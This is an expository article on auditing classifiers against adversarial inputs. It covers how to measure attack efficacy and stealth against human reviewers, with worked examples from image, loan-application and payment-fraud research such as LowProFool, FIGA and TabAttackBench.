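# Efficacy and stealth in adversarial audits of classifiers: measuring attacks that human operators find credible

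## What an adversarial audit measures when people also check the inputs

An adversarial audit tests a classifier by feeding it deliberately altered inputs to find where it errs. Many of the banks, hospitals, border agencies and online platforms that use classifiers also employ people to look at some of the same inputs. For example, a radiologist may read a scan that software has already graded. These people, called *operators*, change what an audit has to measure, because an altered input that the classifier gets wrong may do little harm if the operator sees at once that someone has tampered with it.

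The audit needs two measurements. *Efficacy* is how reliably altered inputs make the classifier give the wrong output. *Stealth* is how likely an altered input is to pass inspection by a human operator or a *software detector*, a program separate from the classifier that screens inputs for signs of tampering. Efficacy is easy to measure, since the auditor only has to run the classifier again. Measuring stealth against a human operator requires human judgements, but many researchers use a computed score instead, called a *proxy metric*.

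### Classifiers, thresholds and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input described by a list of numbers, its features, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) describes a common design that computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. The points where two classes tie for the top score form the decision boundary. With only two classes, a single score and a *decision threshold* are enough. Suppose a bank's model estimates the risk that an applicant will default, and the bank refuses every application that scores above 0.40. If an applicant who scored 0.43 alters an entry or two and the score drops to 0.39, the bank approves the loan, although the applicant is as likely to default as before.

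The altered application is an *adversarial example*. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term broadly, for an input "that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Much of the literature uses it more narrowly, for a small change to an input that the classifier had handled correctly. The narrow usage goes back to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues changed photographs so slightly that people typically could not tell them from the originals, yet a state-of-the-art image classifier labeled them differently.

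An ordinary accuracy test draws inputs at random from a collection with known answers and counts the errors, whereas an audit deliberately searches for errors. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure, but someone who searches for one may well find it. In one of the paper's formulations, the auditor takes each test input, looks for the permitted alteration that worsens the classifier's result most, and averages the effect over all the inputs.

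Auditors can rarely find the worst alteration exactly, so they run a search and report the best attack it finds. A high success rate is solid evidence of weakness. A low one may mean that the classifier is robust or that the search was poor. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 published defences that three follow-up studies had shown to be weaker than their inventors reported.

### Attack success rate and its denominator

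The usual measure of efficacy is the *attack success rate*, the share of correctly classified inputs that the classifier gets wrong after they are altered. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar target recognition, gives the formula and notes that the rate is also called the "fooling rate" and was originally called the "error rate". *SoundBreak* (2026), which attacks models through their audio input, explains that the rate excludes inputs the classifier already got wrong because they would inflate it.

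*TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark for attacks on tabular data, instead divides by all instances, and Carlini and colleagues remark that papers differ on whether an input must first be classified correctly. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 inputs right, and an attack flips 450 of those while the other 100 stay wrong. The success rate is 50% if only the inputs first classified correctly count, and 55% if every wrong answer over all 1,000 inputs counts. An attack that changes nothing would score 0% by the first method and 10% by the second.

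Gilmer and colleagues use the term "test set attack" for an adversary submitting an unmodified input and hoping the classifier gets it wrong. They take this attack seriously, and a bank should too, because a fraudster gains as much from a natural error as from an induced one. The classifier's ordinary error rate already includes these natural errors, so an audit that reports it separately from the attack success rate still accounts for them. If an audit combines the two rates, readers can't tell what the attack contributed.

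The denominator of the success rate should also include inputs for which the attack program finds no alteration that works. An auditor who drops those inputs gets a success rate close to 100% by construction. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, treat the attack as a procedure that returns either a successful altered input or nothing, and they divide by all the inputs they tried.

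The auditor must also say which errors count. A malware author wants the classifier to pass a malicious file as harmless and gains nothing from the opposite mistake, so the success rate should be calculated over the malicious files that the classifier caught before the attack. An attack is harder when it must produce one particular wrong label. Miller and colleagues built altered images against a substitute classifier and tried them on the real one. Over 80% still worked when any wrong label counted, and 56% worked when only the chosen label counted.

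### Measuring the size of an alteration

Auditors usually limit how far the altered input may move from its original. The limit is the *perturbation budget*, written ε, and the ruler is usually a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into a single size. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives the standard formulation, in which the attacker may use any alteration whose norm is less than ε. Three rulers dominate:

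- L0 counts how many entries changed. (Strictly it is not a norm, but the field treats it as one.)
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square the changes, add them, take the square root.
- L∞ is the largest single change.

Which of two changes to an input is smaller depends on the norm used to measure them. Suppose an attacker turns an input of 10, 20 and 30 into 13, 20 and 26. The changes are 3, 0 and −4, so L0 is 2, L2 is √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5 and L∞ is 4. If the attacker instead adds 3 to every entry, L0 rises to 3 and L2 to about 5.2, but L∞ falls to 3. The attacker could therefore make only the first change under an L2 budget of 5, and only the second under an L∞ budget of 3.

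In image work, a typical budget lets each pixel change by at most 8/255 of its range, about 3%. A program can check this limit quickly, and two laboratories can use it to compare results, but it may not correspond to what a person would notice. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found that 27 of the 32 papers it reviewed used pixel norms in their attacks, half of those because other papers had done so. Its own behavioural study found that no pixel norm fits human perception.

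### Small, believable, and still the same thing

Papers on adversarial examples often conflate three properties of an altered input. It may be a small distance from its original. It may be *plausible*, meaning believable to someone who never sees the original. And it may keep its true class, so that a 3 is still a 3 and a malicious program is still malicious. The usual assumption is that a small distance ensures the other two properties, but this is only sometimes true.

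In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), a paper mainly about software, Pierazzi and colleagues formally separated plausibility from preserved meaning. They define preserved semantics through a suite of automated tests, each of which checks that the original and altered objects behave alike. For a program, that can mean giving both versions the same input and requiring the same output. In their plausibility tests, an analyst sees only the altered program and judges whether it looks like a genuine one. They add that such tests are typically manual and hard to automate, which is a large part of why auditors skip them.

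Handwritten digits show how far the properties can come apart. The standard collection, MNIST, consists of images of 784 pixels each.

- Erase most of a thin 1. This takes a few dozen pixels, so the L0 distance is small, but what remains is a speck that nobody would accept as a digit, and it has no class left to keep.
- Replace a 3 with a genuine 8 in someone else's handwriting. Any reviewer would believe it. The distance is large and the class is different.
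- Draw a thick line across a 3. People still read a 3, but the distance is large and the tampering is plain to see.

Gilmer and colleagues drew random lines on MNIST images and needed a median of six attempts per image to make a well-regarded classifier err. They also give a commercial example, the pirated broadcast of a boxing match. Pirates crop the picture or film a television screen to get the stream past an automated copyright filter. Viewers tolerate the obvious damage because they can still watch the fight.

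Two of the properties can also hold while the third fails. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel leaves it believable and its subject unchanged, yet for most images the shift is large in any of these norms. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same observation about slight rotations. A change that is small in norm can also alter the subject, which is more awkward for auditors. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They then asked groups of people to label altered digits and counted a success when 70% agreed on a label other than the original. With pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 and an L∞ budget of 0.3, their automated method changed the human label in 21% of cases. With a budget of 0.4, the success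 rate was 37% for the automated method and 88% for images the researchers altered by hand.

The field took a budget of 0.4 seriously. Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test digits, no alteration within 0.4 could change its answer from the correct label. On the hand-altered images, it agreed with the human labellers 12% of the time. The guarantee held, but people now saw a different digit while the classifier still gave the original answer. Relying on the original label can also make a classifier look worse than it is. If the auditor scores every answer against that label, a classifier that correctly reads the new 5 is recorded as fooled.

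A better distance measure will not fix this in general. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one that always ranks same-class inputs as closer than different-class inputs is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because it would let anyone classify a new input by its nearest labelled neighbour. The problem is milder where the true class is a fact about the world outside the input. For example, editing a loan form, however heavily, does not change how likely the applicant is to repay.

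Some researchers think auditors should drop plausibility as a requirement. *DroidBreaker* (2026), a study of attacks on Android malware detectors, does not enforce it, citing Gilmer and colleagues and objecting that no prior work has validated the notion empirically. That claim seems too strong, since Pierazzi and colleagues mention earlier studies in which domain experts judged whether altered source code looked hand-written and whether printed spectacle frames looked real. It is fair, though, to complain that researchers seldom ask analysts for their judgment. If nobody has measured plausibility properly, measuring it seems better than dropping the requirement.

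### What reviewers catch

To measure stealth against people, an auditor shows them a mixture of altered and unaltered inputs and asks them to flag the suspicious ones. The *detection rate* is the share of altered inputs they flag, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of unaltered inputs they flag. The detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who flags everything catches every attack. Miller and colleagues criticize a well-known benchmark study of software detectors for not reporting false-alarm rates consistently, and the same concern applies just as much to human reviewers.

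Psychologists combine the two rates into a measure of *sensitivity*, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which separates how well reviewers tell altered from unaltered inputs from how ready they are to flag anything:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is about 0.25, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(20%) is about −0.84. Reviewers who flag 60% of altered inputs and 20% of unaltered ones have a d′ of 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09. A team that flags 80% of altered inputs and 60% of unaltered ones catches more attacks, but its d′ is only 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59. When the two rates are equal, d′ is zero and the flags do not distinguish altered inputs from unaltered ones. The formula assumes that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for altered and unaltered inputs. It gives no finite value when either rate is exactly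 0% or 100%, which can easily happen in a study with few reviewers.

### Counting the inputs that pass both

An attack succeeds against the whole system only if the altered input fools the classifier and gets past the reviewer. The *joint success rate* is the share of tested inputs that do both. Malinin and Gales introduced the term for software detectors, objecting that earlier work scored the attack and the detector separately. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) proposes the same measure under the name "undetected rate" and observes that a detector should not be penalized for missing an altered input that never fooled the classifier.

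The joint count can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose an auditor tries a strong attack and a gentle one on the same 1,000 correctly classified inputs, and reviewers then look at every altered input that fooled the classifier.

| | Strong attack | Gentle attack |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs that fool the classifier | 900 | 500 |
| Of those, flagged by reviewers | 540 (60%) | 50 (10%) |
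| Pass both | 360 | 450 |

The strong attack has a higher attack success rate than the weaker one (90% versus 50%) but a lower joint success rate (36% versus 45%). The weaker attack is therefore the greater threat if someone reviews every input. With no reviewers, the strong attack is by far the greater threat. When people check only some of the accepted inputs, which attack is the greater threat depends on how many they check.

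The percentages in the table refer to the inputs that fooled the classifier, so an auditor who measures detection over all the altered inputs cannot multiply the success rate by the share that went undetected. If reviewers flag 600 of the 1,000 strongly altered inputs, the 100 that failed to fool the classifier may or may not be among them, and the number that pass both could be anywhere from 300 to 400. For the gentle attack, with 100 of 1,000 inputs flagged, the range is 400 to 500. Fooling the classifier and being flagged are also likely to go together, since a heavier alteration makes both more likely. It is safer to record both outcomes for each input.

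The joint rate should also be reported with a false-alarm rate, because reviewers could drive the joint rate to zero by rejecting everything. Malinin and Gales set their detector's threshold where the joint success rate equals the share of ordinary inputs that the detector wrongly rejects, and report the rate at that point. In the example above, if reviewers also flag 10% of unaltered inputs, their d′ against the gentle attack is zero, because the 50 altered inputs they stop are no more than they would have stopped among any 500 inputs they reviewed.

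Something like this reversal also occurs in real data, at least when software inspects the inputs. Miller and colleagues varied the strength of a standard attack on small colour photographs and screened the results with their own detector. As the attack grew stronger, the share of altered images that fooled the classifier and escaped detection rose to about 13%, then fell as the changes became more conspicuous to the detector. The 13% figure should not be generalised to other detectors or to people, since the study tested neither, but one would expect a similar rise and fall whenever stronger alterations are easier to spot.

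### Do real attackers keep their changes small?

Gilmer and colleagues think that most of this literature gives its attackers the wrong task. They surveyed papers that propose defences and found that well over fifty used the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random input from the data and may alter it by up to ε in some norm. They then asked which real attackers work under those rules.

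Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what each must preserve. The strictest rule requires a change that nobody could detect even beside the original. A looser one requires only that the content survive, as when someone streams a pirated boxing match. Other attackers can submit anything that looks like a real input, or anything that carries a payload such as an advertisement or a working virus. Some face no constraint at all, such as a thief alone with a stolen phone. The paper gives plausible cases for every rule except the strictest, for which Gilmer and colleagues could not think of a compelling one. They acknowledge that an attacker may benefit from being harder to notice, because the attack is easier to deny or goes undiscovered for longer. Stealth in those cases is a matter of degree, and an attacker who can't make an undetectable change will still use one that people could notice.

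In the best-known example from Gilmer and colleagues, an attacker knocks over a stop sign. Researchers had worried about subtle stickers that make a self-driving car misread the sign, but knocking it over is easier, needs no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. The example most relevant to human review is a checkpoint where a camera matches faces and a guard stands beside it. Earlier work had fooled face recognition with specially printed glasses. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an intruder with a choice would prefer a good prosthetic disguise, because it might fool the guard as well. The disguise has to look plausible, but it doesn't have to resemble the intruder's own face, since the guard never sees that face.

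Carlini and colleagues answered the following year, in a paper that shared a co-author, Ian Goodfellow, with the first. They concede that a norm budget is a very limited model of real threats, but argue that a classifier that fails under small alterations will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker, who has more freedom. The rules are also precise enough for one laboratory to check another's claim. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defended image classifiers, calls resistance to small alterations necessary but not sufficient. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeat the phrase in *Position* and note that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved.

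Carlini and colleagues offer no proof for their "almost certainly", but the judgement seems right, because it is hard to picture a system that a 3% change in pixel values defeats and a determined forger does not. A small budget is therefore a useful test of the classifier itself, though passing it is much weaker evidence than failing it. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading MNIST defence of the time, which had withstood every attempt to break it at an L∞ budget of 0.3. They altered only the background around each digit, with no limit on how much, and the classifier's accuracy fell to zero even though anyone could still read the digits.

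Miller and colleagues argue that changes often do need to be small, because a detector catches large ones whether or not a person is watching. Their evidence concerns machine inspection. For human inspection, Gilmer and colleagues point out that noticing a change depends on how long observers have to decide and whether they have any reason to look for one, and a norm includes neither factor.

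## Loan applications: weighting each change by what an expert would check

A credit officer has reason to check some fields of a loan application more closely than others. An ordinary norm counts a change in income the same as an equal change in any other field. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019) proposed a norm that accounts for how closely an expert would check each field. The team worked mainly at the insurer AXA and the Swiss university EPFL.

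Ballet and colleagues describe a bank customer who enters false information in a loan application to change a model's recommendation to refuse it. They argue that the attack works only if the application stays credible to an expert who may read it. Measures designed for images don't carry over well, because form fields are not interchangeable in the way pixels are. Most people can also tell what a photograph shows and whether it looks altered, whereas judging a loan record takes expertise. Ballet and colleagues assume that an expert concentrates on the few fields that matter most to the decision, so a careful cheat would leave those fields mostly alone and change others.

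### The importance-weighted norm and LowProFool

Write r for the list of changes and v for a list of importance weights, one for each field. The measure multiplies each change by its field's weight and then takes the norm:

perceptibility = ‖v ⊙ r‖

The symbol ⊙ means "multiply entry by entry". Suppose income has a weight of 0.9 and number of pets a weight of 0.1, with both fields on a common scale. Changing income by 0.5 scores 0.45, and changing pets by 2.0 scores 0.20. The change in pets is four times as large but is scored as less than half as perceptible. An applicant who makes both changes scores √(0.45² + 0.20²), or about 0.49, under the L2 norm. The formal definition squares this score, which doesn't affect whether one alteration scores lower than another.

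Their attack, LowProFool (for "low profile"), looks for the alteration that minimises

g(r) = L(x + r, t) + λ‖v ⊙ r‖

Here x is the original application and t is the answer the attacker wants. L is the classification loss, which is small when the model confidently gives the answer t and grows as the model leans the other way. The number λ sets how heavily the search penalises perceptible changes. To see its effect, suppose an applicant has only three options:

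| Option | Loss | Weighted norm | g if λ = 0.5 | g if λ = 2 | g if λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise income by 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.425 | 1.10 | 2.45 |
| Raise pets by 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| Change nothing | 1.2 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

With λ at 0.5, the search raises income, and with λ at 2, it raises the number of pets. Either change gets the loan approved. With λ at 5, the best option is to change nothing, so the attack fails. Raising λ therefore lowers the perceptibility score but also reduces efficacy somewhat.

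The real program changes all the fields together in many small steps and keeps each field's value within the range found in the data. It returns the altered version with the lowest weighted norm among those that fooled the model. Ballet and colleagues tuned λ for each dataset on 50 records they had set aside.

### Results on four credit datasets

Ballet and colleagues trained a neural network on each of four public credit datasets and attacked 250 test records from each. They compared LowProFool with DeepFool, an image attack that looks for the shortest straight-line move across the decision boundary.

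| Dataset | Success rate, LowProFool / DeepFool | Plain norm, LowProFool / DeepFool | Weighted norm, LowProFool / DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 94.0% / 100% | 0.344 / 0.210 | 0.039 / 0.076 |
| Default Credit Card | 85.6% / 99.6% | 0.061 / 0.023 | 0.002 / 0.005 |
| Australian Credit | 96.8% / 100% | 0.710 / 0.500 | 0.210 / 0.263 |
| Lending Club | 94.4% / 99.6% | 0.124 / 0.107 | 0.014 / 0.024 |

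They also tried the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every field by the same amount in a single step. It succeeded on 59% of the Default Credit Card records, 19% of the German ones and none of the others, and its successful alterations were many times larger.

LowProFool's alterations were on average about 1.7 times as large as DeepFool's on the plain norm, but 20% to 60% smaller on the weighted norm. This is expected, because each attack does better on the norm it was designed to minimise. More interestingly, LowProFool lost only 3 to 14 percentage points of efficacy. The models evidently rely enough on low-weight fields that an attacker can change their outputs mostly by altering those fields. Ballet and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the importance the classifier learned to give each field and the importance they had assigned it in advance.

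The averages cover only the alterations that succeeded, which probably makes LowProFool look better than it is. On the Default Credit Card data, its average leaves out the 36 of 250 records on which it failed, while DeepFool's leaves out just one. The missing records are likely to be the harder ones, where the smallest change that alters the classification involves heavily weighted fields. Comparing the two attacks only on records where both succeeded would have been fairer. The success rates also include approvals turned into refusals, which a dishonest applicant would not want.

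Ballet and colleagues judged the size of the alterations in each dataset by comparing them with the distance from a record to its nearest neighbour. On the weighted norm, LowProFool's average alteration was about 6% of that distance for Default Credit Card, 23% for Lending Club and 43% for German Credit, but nearly four times the distance for Australian Credit. DeepFool's was almost five times the distance on Australian Credit, so the cause probably lies in the dataset or the model. The paper doesn't explain the anomaly. LowProFool also had its highest success rate on Australian Credit, so an auditor who looked only at efficacy would consider this the attack's best result.

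### Correlation in place of an expert

The weights should describe how likely an expert is to investigate each field. Ballet and colleagues set each weight from the absolute value of the correlation between the field and the label, without asking any experts. They say they chose correlation because it is simple and could replicate an expert's intuition, and that others could model the expert differently.

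The features an officer checks may not be the ones that correlate most strongly with repayment. An officer may check a salary because a payslip makes that easy, regardless of how well salary predicts repayment. The weights also rely on Pearson's correlation, which captures only straight-line relationships. If the youngest and oldest applicants both default more often than the rest, age could have a correlation near zero, and so a weight near zero, even though an officer would look at it.

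Each field's weight also stays the same whatever value the field takes. In the example above, changing pets by 4.5 units scores the same as changing income by 0.5, but a loan officer who normally ignores pets might well notice an unusually high number of them. LowProFool never exceeds the largest value in the data, but that value may itself be unusual enough to draw attention. The experiments also left out every field with unordered categories, which on a loan form might include occupation or the purpose of the loan.

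A bank could estimate the weights from its own staff instead. It could alter one field at a time by varying amounts, mix the altered applications with genuine ones, and record how often officers query each one. It could then use the same records to test whether the weighted norm predicts detection better than the plain norm, as the whole approach assumes.

### The case for changing the important fields

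Gressel, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance Guided Attack, a Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack for Tabular Datasets*, explicitly disagree with Ballet and colleagues' premise that an attacker should change only the less important fields. Their attack, FIGA, ranks the features by importance and moves the top few towards the average of the class being imitated. For example, a refused applicant would claim a higher income if approved applicants earn more on average.

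FIGA rescales every feature to run from 0 to 1, and the budget ε is a percentage of the sum of the record's rescaled values. If those values add up to 6, a budget of 20% allows a total change of 1.2. The attack divides this equally among the features it changes, so if it changes three, each moves by 0.4, or less if it reaches 0 or 1 first.

Gressel and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 94% across four phishing datasets and the Adult dataset, which is used to predict people's income from census records. On Adult, the closest of the five to a loan form, the attack succeeded every time against all six models, but it required large alterations, with 8 to 13 features changed and budgets of 74% to 114%. The researchers did not measure stealth on this dataset, and they acknowledge that for most tabular data only a human domain expert could judge it.

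Their evidence for stealth comes from phishing pages, where an attacker can add code that the browser never displays. They generated 10,000 altered pages, opened 100 by hand and found that they looked identical to the originals. The average success rate on working pages was 13%. Much of the drop came from their own restrictions, because they only added material to a page, and only eight features could be increased that way without spoiling the page.

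The disagreement largely depends on what the inspector can see. A phishing victim sees the displayed page but not the link counts and script tags that the classifier uses, so changing an important feature may not change how the page looks. A credit officer reads many of the same fields as the model. For loans, Ballet and colleagues' premise therefore seems the better starting point, though FIGA has one advantage. It moves the important fields towards values that are ordinary for an approved applicant, and an officer who never saw the original form may find an ordinary income more believable than a very unusual number of pets. FIGA's imitation of the other class may therefore make a form more plausible than LowProFool's attempt to change it as little as possible. Neither paper tested which kind of form officers would flag more often.

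### Seven properties of an altered record

Later researchers used several criteria instead of a single number. In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) proposed seven properties that an altered record should have to escape notice. They gave formulas for the first four and judged the other three by looking at examples.

- Proximity is the distance between the altered record and its original, in an ordinary norm such as L2 or L∞.
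- Sparsity is the number of fields that changed.
- Deviation is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a change as larger when it goes against the usual relationships between fields.
- Sensitivity divides the change in each numerical field by that field's standard deviation and adds up the results, so that a change counts for more in a field that rarely varies.
- Immutability means that fields such as sex or race stay as they were.
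- Feasibility means that every value stays within a realistic range. Nobody is 200 years old.
- Feature interdependency means that related fields still agree, such as a person's age and age group.

Deviation is the least familiar of these. Suppose income and monthly spending each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Raising both by 1 gives a straight-line distance of 1.41 and a Mahalanobis distance of 1.05. Raising income by 1 and lowering spending by 1 gives the same straight-line distance but a Mahalanobis distance of 3.16, because high earners in this dataset usually spend more.

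He and colleagues describe deviation as a comparison between the altered record and the rest of the data, but their formula uses only the difference between the altered record and its original. It therefore measures how unusual the change is. An altered application that looks exactly like a typical customer's would score badly if its original was far from typical, even though an officer who never sees the original would have no reason to object to it. This measure is closer to minimal alteration than to plausibility, which some image audits estimate with a generative model.

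He and colleagues tested five attacks on three kinds of model and five datasets, but ran LowProFool on only two medical datasets because the others contain categorical fields. LowProFool had the worst stealth of the three attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the model. On a diabetes dataset with logistic regression, its average L2 distance was 0.75, compared with 0.27 for DeepFool and 0.19 for Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W). The comparison is a little unfair to LowProFool, since none of the seven properties uses importance weights.

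In one patient's record, LowProFool raised glucose from 86 to 199 and body mass index from 30 to 67. These two measurements influenced the model most, and are presumably among the first a doctor would read when checking for diabetes. The attack's penalty is meant to steer it away from such fields, but it did not prevent these large changes.

DeepFool broke other rules. Against a neural network trained on the Adult data, it changed the person's race in 10% of altered records and marital status in 17%. On COMPAS, a dataset about the risk of reoffending, it turned an 80-year-old with no prior offences into an 18-year-old with 38 of them, but left the age group as "Greater than 45". FGSM, C&W and projected gradient descent (PGD, roughly FGSM repeated in smaller steps) left the protected fields alone because they couldn't change categories as the researchers had encoded them. None of the three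 has a rule against changing such fields, so He and colleagues don't give them credit for this.

He and colleagues conclude that efficacy and stealth trade off against each other. No attack had both the highest success rate and the best stealth scores. For the three attacks that minimise the change, successful alterations tended to be larger than failed ones. The way they measure success may partly explain this difference in size. Their success rate is the share of all altered records that the model classifies wrongly, and the best rates are close to each model's ordinary accuracy. On German Credit, for example, DeepFool had a success rate of 81% against a logistic regression model with an accuracy of 80.5%.

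We would expect this if DeepFool reversed nearly every prediction, since records the model had originally misclassified would then be classified correctly and counted as failures. Such records often lie near the decision boundary, where a small change can flip the prediction. The "failed" alterations could then be smaller for reasons that have little to do with stealth.

### TabAttackBench and the attack that did nothing

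Several of the same researchers later built *TabAttackBench*, which tests five attacks on four kinds of model and eleven datasets, none about credit. It keeps the four properties that have formulas and drops the three that need knowledge of the subject. It measures deviation as an outlier rate, the share of alterations whose Mahalanobis distance exceeds a statistical threshold. With two fields and a 5% significance level, the threshold would be about 2.45, so in the earlier example, raising income and spending together would pass, but moving them in opposite directions would count as an outlier.

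The benchmark raises each attack's budget until its success rate stops improving, then measures stealth at the budget where this most often happens for that attack. For FGSM, PGD and a closely related attack, that budget allowed every field to change by up to 30% of its range. These three attacks were usually the most successful, but they were conspicuous. On the Adult data, nearly 100% of their alterations were outliers, compared with 14% to 34% for C&W and 20% to 46% for DeepFool, depending on the model.

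The trade-off did not hold on a dataset about electricity prices, where an attacker could have both high efficacy and good stealth scores. C&W fooled three of the four models almost every time, and only 2% to 9% of its alterations were outliers, compared with 60% to 88% for the more forceful attacks.

Some of the best stealth scores, though, come from attacks that did nothing. On a dataset of speech sounds, C&W changed no fields when attacking logistic regression, so its average distance from the originals was zero. *TabAttackBench* presents this as "exceptional proximity", but an attack that leaves a record unchanged cannot change the model's answer. The benchmark's all-records success rate includes records the model already got wrong, so doing nothing would still score about 29% here, the model's ordinary error rate.

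He and colleagues guarded against this in the earlier study by ignoring the stealth scores of any attack with a success rate below 30%. The cut-off removed C&W's results against one type of linear model, including those on German Credit, where the attack's success rate was 18% and the model already got 19.5% of the records wrong. A simpler safeguard is to average stealth only over alterations that turned a right answer into a wrong one, and to report how many there were. *TabAttackBench* includes random noise as a baseline, which helps readers spot attacks that achieve almost nothing.

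### Records that contradict themselves

The three properties that *TabAttackBench* dropped matter a good deal for loans. A bank's software can reject a self-contradictory application before any officer reads it. Suppose a customer asks to borrow 10,000 over 36 months at 12% a year, which makes the monthly payment about 332. An attack might lower the loan to 8,000 and leave the payment at 332. Both numbers are believable and the change may be small in any norm, but the payment should now be about 266.

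Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, built such checks into how they measure efficacy. One of their five datasets comes from Lending Club, an American loan company whose data Ballet and colleagues had also used. In the detailed description of their version, they list ten relations that must hold between its fields, seven of them non-linear, and mark 19 fields as unchangeable because the lender controls them. They attack only records that the model correctly classified as loans to be refused, since that is the class an attacker would want to escape. If an altered record breaks a rule, they count the attack as a failure.

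Their attack combines a gradient search with a second search that weighs three goals: fooling the model, keeping the change small and obeying the rules. On the Lending Club data, five types of neural network had similar ordinary accuracy, between 66% and 70%. Robust accuracy, the accuracy that remains under attack, was below 8% for four of them and 54% for the fifth, a difference that a bank comparing them on ordinary accuracy would have missed. Retraining on altered examples raised the robust accuracy of one of the weakest from 7.9% to 70.3%, but it made the fifth model much worse, even on ordinary records.

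Simonetto and colleagues also tested the models with an attack that ignores the rules. For models that had not been retrained, robustness to that attack did not indicate robustness to the attack that obeys them. An auditor who counts impossible records as successes makes the model look weaker than it is, since the bank's software would have stopped them. Counting them as failures may make the model look stronger than it is, because a better attack could have found a valid record. An earlier benchmark, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), also found that domain knowledge and the size of the budget affect how robust a credit-scoring model appears.

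An application that passes these checks is possible but not necessarily believable. A salary far above the norm for the job could still draw an officer's attention, even if every payment and ratio were calculated correctly. To measure stealth beyond the rules, Simonetto and colleagues simply capped the L2 norm. They explained in 2024 that researchers had proposed several alternatives, including Ballet and colleagues' weighted norm and a measure based on the attacker's costs, but had not tested them against human judgement, so there was no clear reason to prefer one to another.

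## Payment fraud: transactions that investigators may review

Nobody reads every card payment. Fraud-detection software gives each payment a risk score, the firm lets the low-scoring payments through, and investigators look at some of the rest. An altered payment can therefore succeed if the software accepts it before any person sees it, or if an investigator looks at it and lets it go. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), who worked at Sony, tried to build attacks that could succeed in either way. They also tested their attacks on a fraud-detection system in live use.

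### Why an audit needs the real threshold

Fraud is rare. *Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) attacked models trained on a public dataset of 284,807 European card payments, of which only 492 (0.17%) were fraudulent. A model trained on such data gives low scores to almost everything, so firms set the decision threshold well below 0.5. The threshold can also be lower because missing a fraud costs more than stopping an honest customer. If it costs four times as much, a firm should stop any payment whose probability of fraud, p, satisfies 4p > 1 − p, or p > 0.2.

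Cartella and colleagues ran their attacks on a public payment dataset and a private one, but report only that the results were similar to those on loans. They left out the details for the public dataset for lack of space and for the private one for confidentiality. Their main results come from German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applications, where they treated the 300 rejected applications as frauds. This 30% rate is far higher than the rate of real card fraud. They trained a model made of many decision trees and chose a threshold of 0.192. On the validation data, this raised recall, the share of frauds that the model flags, from 38% to 95%. Precision, the share of flagged applications that are frauds, fell from 67% to 43%.

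The team took three attacks, Boundary, HopSkipJump and ZOO, from a public software library. All three assumed a threshold of 0.5 by default, but the lender rejects any application with a risk score above 0.192. An attack might therefore alter an application that scores 0.70 until it scores 0.49, then record a success and stop, even though the lender would still reject it. Every attack had a success rate of 0% with the default threshold and 100% once the researchers supplied the true one.

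An auditor who saw only the first result might have called the model robust. The auditor could just as easily make the opposite error by also scoring the results at 0.5, which would count the application at 0.49 as a success although the real system would stop it.

ZOO needed a further repair. It minimises the distance from the original plus a loss, and its standard loss stops falling once fraud looks no more likely than honesty. Cartella and colleagues replaced it with

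loss = max(risk score − τ, −ν)

where τ is the real threshold. With ν at 0 and τ at 0.192, a score of 0.49 has a loss of 0.298, so the search continues until the score is down to 0.192. A larger ν rewards the attack for going some way below the threshold, which is useful if the attacker isn't sure how the real model will score the record.

### A distance based on which fields investigators check

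To measure stealth, Cartella and colleagues weighted each change by whether investigators check the field and by the field's importance to the model, v, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their formula reduces to two cases:

weight of a checked field = α + βv

weight of an unchecked field = β(1 − v)

The auditor chooses α and β, each between 0 and 1. The distance is an ordinary norm of the weighted changes. With both constants at 0.5, the weights are:

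| | Important to the model (v = 0.8) | Unimportant (v = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators check the field | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Investigators ignore the field | 0.10 | 0.40 |

An attack that minimises this distance targets fields that influence the model but that investigators ignore. LowProFool, by contrast, gave a high weight to any field that correlated strongly with the outcome.

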